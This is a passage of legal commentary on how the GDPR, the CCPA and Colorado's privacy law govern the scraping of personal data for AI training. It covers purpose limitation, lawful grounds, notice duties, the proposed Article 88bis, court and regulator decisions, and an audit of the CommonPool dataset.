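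Colorado has the most detailed rule of the three on stating purposes. Rule 6.06, reproduced in the Colorado Code of Regulations' *Purpose Specification* (2023), requires a controller to state the express purposes for each category of personal data in both its public notices and its internal documents, with enough detail for people to understand how it uses that category. A developer that has written a single purpose for its whole crawl has not yet complied. The controller should not use one broad purpose to justify present or future activities that are "only remotely related", or list so many possible purposes that the statement becomes uninformative.

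### A statement that fails and one that passes

Suppose the Texas company that holds the example dataset publishes this statement:

> We collect publicly available information from the internet to develop and improve our AI technology.

The sentence gives no type of system, no capabilities and no categories of data. It could cover a chatbot this year and a face-search engine next year. "Publicly available information" is also inaccurate, because some of the crawl falls outside the US definitions of that term. A better version would be:

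> We copy news pages, forum posts and photographs from public websites to train a generative AI model. The model will answer questions, draft, summarise and translate text, and describe pictures. We will sell it to businesses and individuals in the United States and the EU. We use names, usernames and posts only as examples of how people write, and photographs only to teach the model to describe scenes. We do not use this material to identify people, build profiles of them or answer questions about private individuals. We do not need contact details, and we remove any we find.

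This version states the type of system, its capabilities, the commercial objective and how each category of data will be used, and it rules out some uses. The company can also use it to identify pages in its crawl that it cannot justify. The people-search directory contains little more than contact details, so the stated purpose gives the company no reason to keep those million pages. Turning the faces in the photo album into templates that can identify people would contradict the statement. The company must either remove such material or write another purpose and defend it.

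A specific statement of purpose also lets a regulator check the model against it. If the finished model readily answers questions about private individuals, the notice will be evidence against the company. Vague wording is itself a weakness under all three laws, although some lawyers will prefer it to avoid this risk.

### Whether "training AI" can ever be specific enough

Some critics argue that purpose limitation cannot work for general-purpose models. A stated purpose restrains a controller only if it rules out some uses, and a general language model can attempt almost any task that involves text, so a list of its capabilities rules out very little. If a developer tells someone it will use her forum posts to train a model that "answers questions and generates text", she cannot tell whether her posts will help somebody draft a lease or a fraudulent email.

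In *Artificial intelligence*, a response to such objections, CNIL accepts that a developer cannot define every future application when it trains a model. It considers the purpose limitation principle satisfied if the developer has defined the type of system and its main possible functions. Training then has its own purpose, and whoever later uses the model has to define a purpose for that use. CNIL tells developers to remind their customers of this. In its *Summary of contributions* (2024) to a public consultation, CNIL acknowledged that many developers only adapt existing models, which blurs the line between development and use. It kept the separate development phase because building a model from scratch involves the most data and therefore carries risks for the people concerned.

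The reply rebuts the claim that no purpose could ever qualify. A developer that collected text for a language model, and said so, could not simply use the same dataset to train a system that recognises speakers by their voices. But the purpose does little to limit which text the developer collects. The sample purpose for a language model ends in "etc." and covers most of what people do with writing, so nearly every page on the web is of some use for it. Any effective limit on the crawl has to come from the rules on data minimisation and, in the EU, from weighing people's interests against the developer's. The list of capabilities in the purpose also has to grow as new ones become foreseeable. A developer starting now can foresee that its model will operate other software and carry out tasks unattended, which the sample does not mention.

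### A firm that trains on its own users' data

The EDPB calls data first-party if the controller collected it from the people themselves, and third-party if it came from elsewhere, including through scraping. The draft guidelines on scraping do not cover an organisation's own data, though the GDPR still applies to it. For a firm that wants to train on its own users' data, the main question about purpose is whether training is compatible with the reason it collected the data.

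In this hypothetical example, all three laws apply to the operator of a forum for people in debt. The operator approves each new member, and only members can read the posts. Since 2015, the operator has stated in its privacy notice that it uses posts to run the forum. It now wants to train a general language model on all the old posts and sell access to the model. Because members wrote for a restricted audience, the posts are unlikely to count as publicly available information, whereas members' posts about themselves on an open forum generally would.

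Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. California's test is in regulation 7002, in the current text from the CPPA (2026), and starts from what people reasonably expected when the business collected their information. Five factors determine those expectations:

- the relationship between the person and the business;
- the type, nature and amount of the information;
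- its source, and how the business collects or processes it;
- how clear and prominent the business's disclosures were;
- how apparent the involvement of other companies was.

The business then compares those expectations with the new purpose and assesses how strong the link between them is. Colorado's Rule 6.08, *Secondary Use* (Colorado Code of Regulations, 2023), lists seven factors that a controller "may consider". The table applies the factors from all three tests to the forum.

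| Factor | Where it appears | The debt forum |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | All three | Weak: running a discussion board has little to do with selling a text generator |
| Reasonable expectations | CCPA and Colorado act; in the GDPR, the preamble only | Members expected other members to read their posts |
| Relationship and context | All three | Members confided in a closed group that the operator had promised to run |
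| Nature of the data | All three | Detailed accounts of private financial trouble |
| Consequences for the person | GDPR and Colorado act; the CCPA considers them under necessity and proportionality | The model might repeat a member's story to a stranger |
| Safeguards | GDPR and Colorado act; the CCPA considers them under necessity and proportionality | Replacing usernames helps only a little, because the stories themselves can identify people |
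| Who is involved in the new use | Colorado act; the CCPA considers whether other companies' involvement is apparent | The same operator, but with customers unknown to the members |

The training would very probably fail all three tests. In a closely parallel example in California's regulation, the CPPA sees only a weak link between storing someone's files in the cloud and using them to research and develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The test also considers whether the new purpose is one of the act's listed business purposes, which include internal research for technological development. That would probably not help the operator, because the facial recognition example also involves research and development. In the EU, Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research, with proper safeguards, as not incompatible with the original purpose, but a commercial text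 generator is unlikely to meet the criteria for research.

The result would be different if the operator trained a small model to spot loan scams on the forum. Members want a forum without scammers, the model would serve the purpose they joined for, and nobody outside would use it. Under the regulation, repairing errors in a service someone has requested is strongly linked to providing it, and filtering out scams is similar. How the operator will use the model matters much more than the fact that it trains one.

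In Colorado, the operator could argue only weakly that its posts from 2015 are exempt because of their age. Rule 6.08 requires consent for uses incompatible with purposes "disclosed on or after July 1, 2023", but the act's own duty to avoid secondary use, in the Colorado Revised Statutes, contains no such date, and the operator was still displaying the same notice after July 2023. The act's exemption for internal research is a better argument, though a doubtful one for a model that the operator sells to the public. An operator that remains unsure could ask the attorney general's office for an opinion letter. Amendments adopted in December 2024 created a process for issuing these letters, according to Byte Back's *New Colorado Privacy Act Rules Adopted* (2024).

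If training is incompatible with the original purpose, the operator needs consent under all three laws, and in California it must also issue a new notice. The CPPA's regulations require the operator to offer consent to training separately from consent to the ordinary service, and to make refusing as easy as accepting. Neither silence nor acceptance of general terms of use counts as consent, and members can usually withdraw their consent at any time. Fox Rothschild's *What do you need to know about the latest revisions*, a law firm's summary of draft Colorado rules, similarly reports that when a change to a privacy notice amounts to a secondary use, the controller needs consent to use data it collected before the change.

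The operator therefore has to ask each member for permission before training on the old posts. Adding a sentence about AI to its notice is not enough. Many of those who wrote in 2015 will have changed email addresses or lost interest, and the operator must leave out the posts of everyone who does not reply.

### A stranger that scrapes pages published for another purpose

The Texas company, by contrast, had no part in deciding why posts on the patients' forum in its crawl were written or published. The patients wrote to compare symptoms, and the forum's owner published their posts to run the forum. The question is whether the company's training has to be compatible with those purposes.

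The better reading of the GDPR is that a company that scrapes a website needs its own purpose. The European Data Protection Board treats a scraper and a later developer as separate controllers because each sets its own objectives, and the same reasoning applies equally to a website and whoever scrapes it. The scraper decides to copy the pages and why, so it is a new controller making a new collection. Article 5(1)(b) therefore requires it to have a specified purpose from that moment, and it cannot rely on the website's purpose.

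A regulator could, however, treat the original purpose as following the data from one controller to the next, because Article 6(4) refers to the purpose for which "the personal data have been collected" without saying who collected them. Neither the draft guidelines on scraping nor Opinion 28/2024 settles the point. The guidelines refer readers to the opinion for purpose limitation, but the EDPB left compatibility out of the opinion, noting only that it might be relevant and that national authorities should assess whether it applies. The website's purpose matters in any case, because people's interest in controlling what happens to posts they published for some other reason weighs against a scraper that relies on legitimate interest.

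An organisation that scrapes data for its own use and later passes it on has to test whether the transfer is compatible with its original purpose. If a university group crawls forums to study dialects and then sells the crawl to a chatbot developer, the sale is a new use of the data. The developer needs its own purpose before it downloads anything.

California's rule is harder to satisfy for data about strangers. Regulation 7002 requires even the original purpose of collection to match people's reasonable expectations, so stating a precise purpose is not enough. One example is a mobile number in the people-search directory that does not count as publicly available information. Its owner has no relationship with the company, did not supply the number to it, has seen no notice from it and probably does not know that it exists. Nearly every factor in the regulation therefore weighs against the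 company. The regulation also allows another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection, but that test depends on the same expectations and fails for the same reason. That leaves consent, which the company would have to get from someone it has never dealt with.

The company's best reply is that everyone now knows AI developers scrape the web. The European Data Protection Board, discussing expectations under the GDPR's legitimate-interest test, accepts that people may be aware that others will reuse what they post, but not that they can always expect this in every situation and for every purpose. That concession covers only what people put online themselves, so it does not help much with a telephone number that a directory obtained elsewhere. Regulation 7002 therefore comes close to requiring consent for scraped information outside the exclusion for publicly available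 information, which is why developers and the agency's staff care so much about how wide the exclusion is.

Colorado's test is easier for a stranger to pass. Rule 6.08 defines the specified purpose as the one the controller disclosed to consumers "at or before the time" of collection or processing. A company that publishes a detailed notice, then crawls, then trains the model it described has arguably done only what it specified, with no secondary use. But a notice on the website of a company that people have never heard of tells them very little, and the rule's reference to data collected or processed "from Consumers" suggests that its drafters were thinking of firms with customers. A regulator could reasonably argue that the company disclosed nothing to anyone. If such a notice does count as disclosure, Colorado applies a lighter purpose test to a stranger that scrapes members' posts than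 to the operator the members trusted with them.

### Enforcement so far

The most important purpose-limitation case in the three jurisdictions is about advertising. On 1 July 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a complaint against Healthline Media, which runs a health information website, and a $1.55 million settlement, then the largest under the CCPA. He finalised it on 28 July, according to Goodwin's *CA AG's $1.55M Healthline Settlement* (2025). *California AG Secures Record $1.55M CCPA Settlement Against Healthline*, by Razmazma, Ratican and Tanaka, describes allegations that Healthline kept sharing readers' information for targeted advertising after they had opted out. The company also allegedly gave advertisers the titles of articles people had read, which could suggest that a reader had HIV, Crohn's disease or multiple sclerosis.

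The attorney general argued that targeting advertisements with such information was incompatible with Healthline's stated purposes. Kirk Nahra and Ali Jessani of the law firm WilmerHale, cited in PPC Land's *Healthline settles largest CCPA violation case for $1.55 million*, called the case the first in which a state regulator had focused enforcement on the CCPA's purpose limitation principle, not only on procedural failures.

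The complaint's reasoning would also affect AI developers. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the complaint argued that even detailed disclosures may break the rule if the purposes "differ substantially from the consumer's reasonable expectations". This reading relies on the five factors in regulation 7002 and goes beyond the text of the statute. By the same reasoning, a firm whose privacy policy said "we may use your content to train AI models" could still break the rule if its users had no reason to expect that use. But Steptoe's *Four Takeaways for CCPA-Covered Businesses From the Healthline Settlement* notes that Healthline admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement shows how the attorney general reads the regulation but leaves open whether a court would agree.

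California's regulators have since applied the purpose limitation principle to other uses of data. BakerHostetler's *California Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists the principle among their enforcement priorities and reports that they are especially focused on surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal information to set prices. The regulators believe this practice may breach the principle.

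European disputes have directly concerned AI training, but mostly its lawful basis. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of public posts on X to train the Grok models. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne declined to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, in a ruling that mainly concerned legitimate interest.

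## Finding a lawful ground for scraping and giving notice

Besides a specific purpose, a developer needs one of the GDPR's six lawful grounds: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, the protection of somebody's life, a public task, or legitimate interest. A private company that copies strangers' web pages has no contract with the people on them and no legal duty to copy anything, so in practice it must choose between consent and legitimate interest.

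### Why consent rarely works

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A scraper can seldom ask for it in time, because it does not know who appears on a page until it has copied the page, and copying personal data already counts as processing. The European Data Protection Board thinks scrapers most probably cannot rely on consent, since they have no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually no way to reach each of them.

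The board does not treat making a page accessible to everyone as consent to scraping for a specific purpose, and some people do not even know that their data is online. The absence of a robots.txt file is not consent either, because the site's owner writes that file and the people described on the site usually have no say in it.

Even if a developer managed to collect consent, people could withdraw it at any time, and the EDPB notes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Consent suits small, targeted projects, such as one that asks two hundred bloggers for permission to use their archives.

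### Interest and necessity

Legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, permits processing without consent if the controller passes all three of these tests. The controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's AI examples are building a conversational agent to assist users, detecting fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to law. The case concerned the Dutch tennis association, which had passed members' details to sponsors for payment, and the court rejected the Dutch authority's argument that only interests recognised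 in legislation qualify. After that ruling, a developer planning a real product should pass the first test easily, but one that collects data in case it proves useful some day should not.

Processing passes the necessity test only if it helps the developer reach its aim and no equally effective but less intrusive method exists. The EDPB suggests that narrowing the collection criteria, instead of scraping the internet broadly, may be crucial to passing, and it mentions pseudonymised and synthetic data as possible alternatives.

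The sensible way to apply the necessity test is to ask whether the model needs each kind of source. Developers can fairly object to testing each page, because a large model learns from billions of sentences and removing any one page would change it imperceptibly, so no page would be necessary. Testing the whole crawl as a single block would exclude nothing. The Texas company can argue that its model needs forum posts to learn how people write informally. It has no comparable argument for the people-search directory, which it already had no reason to keep under its stated purpose.

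### Balancing and reasonable expectations

The third test compares the developer's interest with the effects on the people in the dataset. The most obvious effect is that people lose control over material they published for another reason. The EDPB also describes a "chilling effect", in which people who feel watched stop saying what they think. It considers the risk greater if others could use the model to identify people who wrote anonymously, especially if the model is connected to a web search tool. Deepfakes are another possible harm.

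Private or sensitive material and material about children weigh more heavily against the developer, and so does the scale of the scraping. Each additional website increases the interference with privacy, and one crawl may collect many years of information about a person because people rarely delete what is online. In its favor, the developer may argue that its safeguards make a particular harm unlikely.

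Much then depends on what people could reasonably expect. The board lists several considerations:

- the kind of website, such as a social network or a forum;
- how public the material was, so that an open blog counts as more public than a post with restricted access;
- technical barriers to scraping, such as robots.txt files and CAPTCHAs;
- any relationship between the person and the developer;
- who the person is, for instance a minor or a public figure.

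Two of its examples differ mainly in what the website does. In Example 4, a person uploads data to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. That person can reasonably expect third parties to use the data to develop AI models. In Example 5, the platform blocks scrapers through robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so its users cannot reasonably expect this use.

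Most websites resemble neither platform, since they do not forbid scraping and never mention it to their users. The EDPB's rule of thumb for these sites is that people are more likely to expect reuse of material that they themselves made visible to everyone. This helps a developer argue that a patient could expect reuse of their own posts on an open forum, but not of a news report in which someone else describes them. A notice on the developer's own website helps only a little, because the EDPB does not accept that informing people of a use is enough to make them expect it.

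Older data raises a further difficulty, because someone who wrote a blog in 2009 could not have expected a generative model to learn from it. The draft does not say so directly, but it bases its concession about public awareness on recent technological developments and lists limits based on time periods among possible safeguards.

### Safeguards that can change the result

If people's interests outweigh the developer's, the developer can still try to reduce the effects with mitigating measures. Those the EDPB lists include:

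- leaving out publications that could expose someone to abuse, prejudice or physical harm;
- leaving out pages behind a login, and open pages whose accessibility the people on them may not realise, such as an online directory of names, addresses and contact details;
- publishing an updated list of scraped websites;
- letting people object before collection begins, for example through an opt-out list on which they identify their accounts;
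- replacing names with placeholders during training;
- removing duplicate passages, which makes memorisation less likely.

These measures should go beyond what the GDPR requires. That condition is hard to apply because the same list includes deleting unnecessary data and leaving out certain categories of data, much of which the duty of data minimisation already requires. So a regulator could refuse to count half of a developer's safeguards. The opt-out list is safer to rely on. The draft describes it as discretionary, and the GDPR lets people object only to processing that concerns them, which they rarely know about in advance.

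The draft's last two examples on legitimate interest mark the two ends of the range. In Example 6, an organisation collects many publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generation tool. It takes no additional steps to protect the recordings or limit unlawful or malicious reuse, and the EDPB concludes that it cannot rely on legitimate interest. Because the facts include this lack of safeguards, the example does not show that voice cloning can never rely on legitimate interest.

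Example 7 is a system that generates text. Its developer:

- uses only freely accessible sources in which people have manifestly made the content public themselves;
- leaves out works whose owners have objected to text and data mining under EU copyright law;
- limits memorisation and the reproduction of training data;
- restricts problematic outputs by technical or contractual means;
- helps people exercise their rights where it can identify them;
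- names its sources in a public privacy policy.

In such a case, the board says, the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

The first condition excludes information that people did not make public themselves, such as a news report about a town councillor or a forum post about a neighbour. A developer that followed Example 7 exactly would have to drop most journalism and much of the conversation on forums, which no developer of a large general-purpose model is likely to do. A developer can be fairly confident of passing if it meets every condition, but if it meets only some, it has to make its own case, and the draft gives it little help in predicting the result.

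In the example dataset, the news report should pass. It concerns the councillor's public role, so the intrusion is small, and people expect news to be widely reused. The forum is much more doubtful, even apart from the separate rules on health data, because the posts are intimate and the patients wrote them for one another. The people-search directory fails the necessity test and would also be weak in the balancing test, because the EDPB lists such directories among the sources to exclude. The photo album and the school club page raise further questions about faces and children, beyond this test.

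### The Cologne judgment

European courts have had few chances to apply the three tests to AI training. The leading decision came from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 23 May 2025. Meta had announced in April that it would start training its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU on 27 May. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked for an urgent injunction, and the court refused it.

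The court accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest. It found the processing necessary because training required large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably and completely anonymise, and no less intrusive means would have been equally effective. In the balancing test, it gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find, and would leave out direct identifiers such as users' names, email addresses and postal addresses. It had told users about the plan, and they could keep their posts out of the training by making them private or filling in an objection form. The court doubted that people could have expected AI training when they wrote their older posts, but still decided for Meta. It also ruled that the GDPR's prohibition on processing special categories of data did not prevent the training.

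The Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta in the EU, had reviewed the plan and not stopped it. Hamburg's authority had opened an urgent procedure against Meta but dropped it days after the judgment. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. Both cases concerned only interim relief, so a court hearing a full claim could reach a different view or refer the question to the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled on it.

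The judgment is less useful to scrapers than to platforms. Meta could notify its users inside its own apps and give them an objection form, and the court relied on both facts. The Texas company can publish a form too, but the patients on the forum have no accounts with it, so few of them will learn that the form exists. The closest it can come to Meta's position is to open an opt-out list well before it starts its crawl and publicise the list widely.

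### The Italian fine

By contrast, Italy's data protection authority ruled against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and announced a fine of €15 million in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal ground, had not informed people properly, had not notified the authority of a data breach in March 2023, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy over the period, and challenged it in court. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

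The fine is therefore poor authority, but the duty to choose a lawful ground before scraping does not depend on it. A developer that writes its legitimate-interest assessment only after a regulator asks for one has missed that step, even if the assessment is convincing.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed adding an Article 88c on AI to the GDPR. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus Report V3* (2026) by the privacy organisation noyb. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article would recognise the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest, still subject to necessity and balancing. Controllers would have to show safeguards, including data minimisation,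 transparency and an unconditional right to object.

An unconditional right to object would be stronger than present law. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interest, but the controller may continue if it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, rights and freedoms.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe (2026) reported that the two bodies favoured the AI provision as long as it came with safeguards. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes a less favourable response, in which the conditions for applying the provision would need clarifying if it stayed in the final text. Neither account describes them as opposing legitimate interest as a ground for AI, which the EDPB had already accepted in its opinion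 of December 2024.

The Council changed its mind twice. In its second compromise text, dated 15 April, it explicitly rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe. A text of 21 May added language suggesting that AI developers might rely on legitimate interest, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. By June, however, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still listed the AI provision among the reforms the Council had removed. It found that most of what remained had moved into guidance and recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, which may be where the May language sat.

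The article returned in September, renumbered as Article 88bis, in a draft from the Irish government, which held the Council's presidency. noyb's *KI* (2026), a statement in German, published the leaked draft. Germany had asked for more, including limits on people's rights to information and correction. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European teachers' unions objected that the draft had dropped the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and objection.

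The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to Cornelißen, Article 88bis allows controllers to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), and safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply whatever ground the controller uses. A narrower exception covers sensitive data that ends up in training sets unintentionally. In Cornelißen's account, the conditional right to object that people already have replaces the unconditional one.

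Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's recorded complaints concerned cookie rules and trade secrets, so it would be a mistake to read its vote as a defence of privacy.

### The arguments over Article 88bis

Supporters of the AI provisions want legal certainty. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that generally argues for lighter regulation, called the provisions "welcome and necessary" in its comments to the EU. It wanted the law to confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*, a vendor's guide, claims that uncertainty over this legal ground deterred AI investment in Europe and drove developers elsewhere.

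An article in the regulation would also bind every national authority and court, whereas today each applies the general test for itself. This might matter because they can disagree, as they did over Meta's plan. Within a few weeks in 2025, the Irish authority let the plan proceed, the Hamburg authority opened an urgent procedure against it, and a court in Cologne ruled in Meta's favour. A company with less money for lawyers might have dropped the plan.

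EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, argues against the article. It accepts that legitimate interest can be a ground if controllers apply the three steps correctly, but warns that courts could presume large-scale reuse is lawful under a dedicated provision before anyone weighs the interests. That would weaken purpose limitation and leave the right to object with little effect. The paper also objects to singling out one technology, since the GDPR otherwise treats all processing alike.

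noyb's *AI* (2026) is much harsher. It calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" under which processing in the context of AI would be lawful automatically, including the use of chats and social media posts from decades ago. It adds that the Council's safeguards are references to Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, which would apply even if the new article did not mention them.

"Automatically" looks like an overstatement, because both Cornelißen and Rudl report that Article 6 remains the legal basis, and a controller that relies on Article 6(1)(f) has to pass all of its tests. But noyb is right that repeating existing duties adds no protection. On the narrowest reading, Article 88bis settles only whether AI development is a legitimate interest, which developers could already show without much trouble. That would bring little of the certainty its supporters want, since the hard disputes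 are about necessity and balancing. If courts infer from it that the legislature has already done part of the balancing, it would bring more certainty, but EDRi's warning would come true. Lokke Moerel of Morrison & Foerster, a law firm that advises businesses, also criticized the Commission's original proposals, writing that they "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

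None of this is law yet, and negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October. According to a Council of the EU document, the heads of government asked in March 2026 for agreement on simplification measures before the end of the year, a deadline the package will miss. Until an amendment takes effect, a developer has to pass the existing three tests, and planning a crawl around Article 88bis would be unwise.

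### Notice when nobody can be contacted

A controller with a lawful ground for scraping must still notify the people whose data it collects. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets personal data from a source other than the person must tell them who it is, why it has the data, which ground it relies on, what categories of data it holds, where the data came from and what rights they have. It must normally do so within a month.

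Article 14(5)(b) excuses controllers from informing people where doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns that controllers should not rely on this exception routinely unless they are processing data for archives, research or statistics, but accepts that a scraper may qualify. The scraper has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing, for the dataset as a whole, considering how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards the scraper has adopted.

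In the draft's Example 2, a developer collects a very large volume of social media pages and forum posts that go back 20 years and contain no direct identifiers. It has no link to the people who wrote them, and there may be millions, so writing to each would be disproportionate. It publishes the notice on its website and takes further steps, such as leaving out pages that directly identify people. In Example 3, a provider wants to fine-tune a language model on the last two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people. The provider holds their full names, email addresses and participant numbers, and the data is recent, so it should inform each of them.

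This is somewhat perverse, since a developer that gathers more data about more people has a lighter duty. Excluding directly identifiable people, as in Example 2, partly addresses the problem. But if regulators required this, large crawls would lose most news reporting, and the draft presents it only as one appropriate measure among others.

A controller that relies on the exception must make the information public. The EDPB expects this notice to give the ground for processing, describe the crawler and identify the sources precisely. If a full list of sources is impossible, the controller should list as many as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why. It is good practice to publish a searchable list of the domain names and addresses of scraped pages, with the dates of collection. Someone who buys or downloads a finished dataset should also tell people how to contact the original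 scraper.

A developer using an untargeted crawler can produce the searchable list quite easily, because the crawler's log already contains every web address it visited. Developers have other reasons to keep such lists private, such as avoiding copyright claims and withholding information from competitors.

### What the US laws require instead

| Question | GDPR | CCPA | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
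| Does ordinary personal data need a lawful ground? | Yes, one of six, before scraping starts | No, but unexpected uses can need consent | No, but incompatible secondary uses need consent |
| Must a scraper tell each person? | Yes, unless impossible or disproportionate | Not if it obtains the data indirectly and neither sells nor shares it | No |
| What must it publish? | The Article 14 information, including sources | A privacy policy, updated at least every 12 months | A privacy notice listing categories of data, purposes and rights |
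| What can people refuse? | Processing based on legitimate interest, unless the controller has compelling grounds | Sale, and sharing for advertising | Sale, targeted advertising and some profiling |

The CCPA ordinarily requires a business to give notice at or before the time it collects personal information. This rule suits a shop with a checkout page but makes little sense for a crawler, so California's regulation 7012 exempts a business that neither collects information directly from the consumer nor controls its direct collection, provided that it does not sell or share the information. A company that scrapes websites to train its own model can qualify for this exemption, but it still needs a privacy policy that lists the categories of information it collects, the sources and the purposes. The Colorado Privacy Act has no special rule for indirect collection and requires only that the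 notice be accessible, clear and meaningful.

Under both the CCPA and the Colorado Privacy Act, a scraper that sells the data must disclose the sale, offer a way to opt out and honour opt-outs. Both laws define a sale to include an exchange for "other valuable consideration", so two AI developers that swap datasets without paying each other may both be sellers. Both also require businesses to respect opt-out signals that a person's browser sends automatically. The browser sends these signals only to websites the person visits, so a dataset seller will not receive them from people who have never visited its site.

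California deals with this partly through a register of data brokers, which Colorado lacks. Under California's Delete Act of 2023, a business is a data broker if it knowingly gathers personal information about people who have no direct relationship with it, and sells that information. Brokers must register with the state privacy agency every January and face a fine of $200 for each day they fail to. A registered broker need not give notice at collection if its registration links to a privacy policy that explains how to opt out. Since 2026, brokers have also had to declare whether they sold consumers' data to, or shared it with, a developer of generative AI in the past year, which may become the easiest way for Californians to find out who has been buying it.

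Since January 2026, a third California statute, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether the datasets contain personal information. It has no revenue or size threshold, so it can bind a company that is too small for the CCPA to cover.

The Texas company's notice in the EU would list the sites it crawled, the dates and the categories of data, and would explain how to object. Once the company has dropped the directory, it can argue that writing to everyone else would take disproportionate effort. That argument wouldn't hold for a councillor considered alone, whose office address is printed in the same news report and whom the company could easily email. But the board's instruction to judge the dataset as a whole probably excuses the company from sending that email.

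In California, if the company scraped the pages itself, the CCPA does not bind it and its only remaining duty is under AB 2013. If it bought the crawl, the seller has more duties, because it passed on the details of roughly 116,000 Californians in the directory alone. That makes the seller a business under the CCPA and a data broker that has to register, unless enough of those entries are publicly available information.

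## Collecting and keeping no more than is needed

A developer with a lawful ground to scrape for a stated purpose is still not entitled to everything its crawler can reach. All three laws impose a duty of data minimisation, which limits how much personal data the developer may collect and how long it may keep that data.

### What each law limits

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR covers all processing, so a developer must be able to justify collecting a page, storing it and training on it. The European Data Protection Board expects the developer to assess what data its model needs before scraping begins, so that it collects only that data.

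California's statute covers collection, use, retention and sharing. Under regulation 7002(d), a business must consider the minimum personal information its purpose requires, the harm processing could do to people, and any safeguards against that harm. The CPPA gives an example of each. To fill an order and email a confirmation, an online shop may need the customer's order, payment and shipping details and email address. Precise location data that shows visits to a clinic can reveal something about a person's health. Encryption or automatic deletion might reduce such risks. The same test applies when people have consented to a purpose, so a forum whose members agree to training on their posts could not also collect their phone numbers unless the training required them.

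The duty in the Colorado Revised Statutes is narrower, covering only the collection of personal data, which must be limited to what is reasonably necessary for the specified purposes. Rule 6.07 adds duties on storage. Under the version current to September 2024, reproduced in the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Data Minimization*, a controller must determine the minimum data needed for each purpose, and either set dates for erasing it or review it periodically. The controller must delete whatever it no longer needs, as must any processors that received the data. Photographs and voice recordings of people need a documented review at least once a year. A company could argue that the attorney general had no power to extend a duty on collection to storage, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

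None of the three laws caps the number of records, because the amount needed depends on the purpose. A clinic's booking system may need one phone number for each patient, while a language model may need billions of sentences and no phone numbers. A numerical cap would restrict the model's developer where it has good reason to use a lot of text, but would let it keep a small file of phone numbers it has no use for. The EDPB accepts that minimisation allows training on large volumes of data but prohibits training on personal data the developer does not need.

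The CCPA and Colorado duties do not apply to publicly available information, but software that finds a phone number on a page cannot determine whether the person it belongs to posted it.

### What auditors have found in scraped datasets

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its creators built it from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, and released it in 2023. Before release, they filtered out toxic material and set the download tool to blur faces by default.

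The auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to read any text inside the images, then searched that text and the captions with keywords and with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal information. Presidio often flagged random digits as identity numbers, so the auditors checked its results by hand and counted only confirmed cases. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates.

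The auditors had to do a lot of checking to estimate the number of résumés. A keyword search found 3,770 likely images, 3,634 of which downloaded. After removing fakes and illegible documents, the auditors had 805. They then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news article matched it on at least three details, such as employer, city and graduation year. This left 168, from which they estimated that the full dataset holds between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Many gave home addresses, dates of birth or details of other people, such as referees and children.

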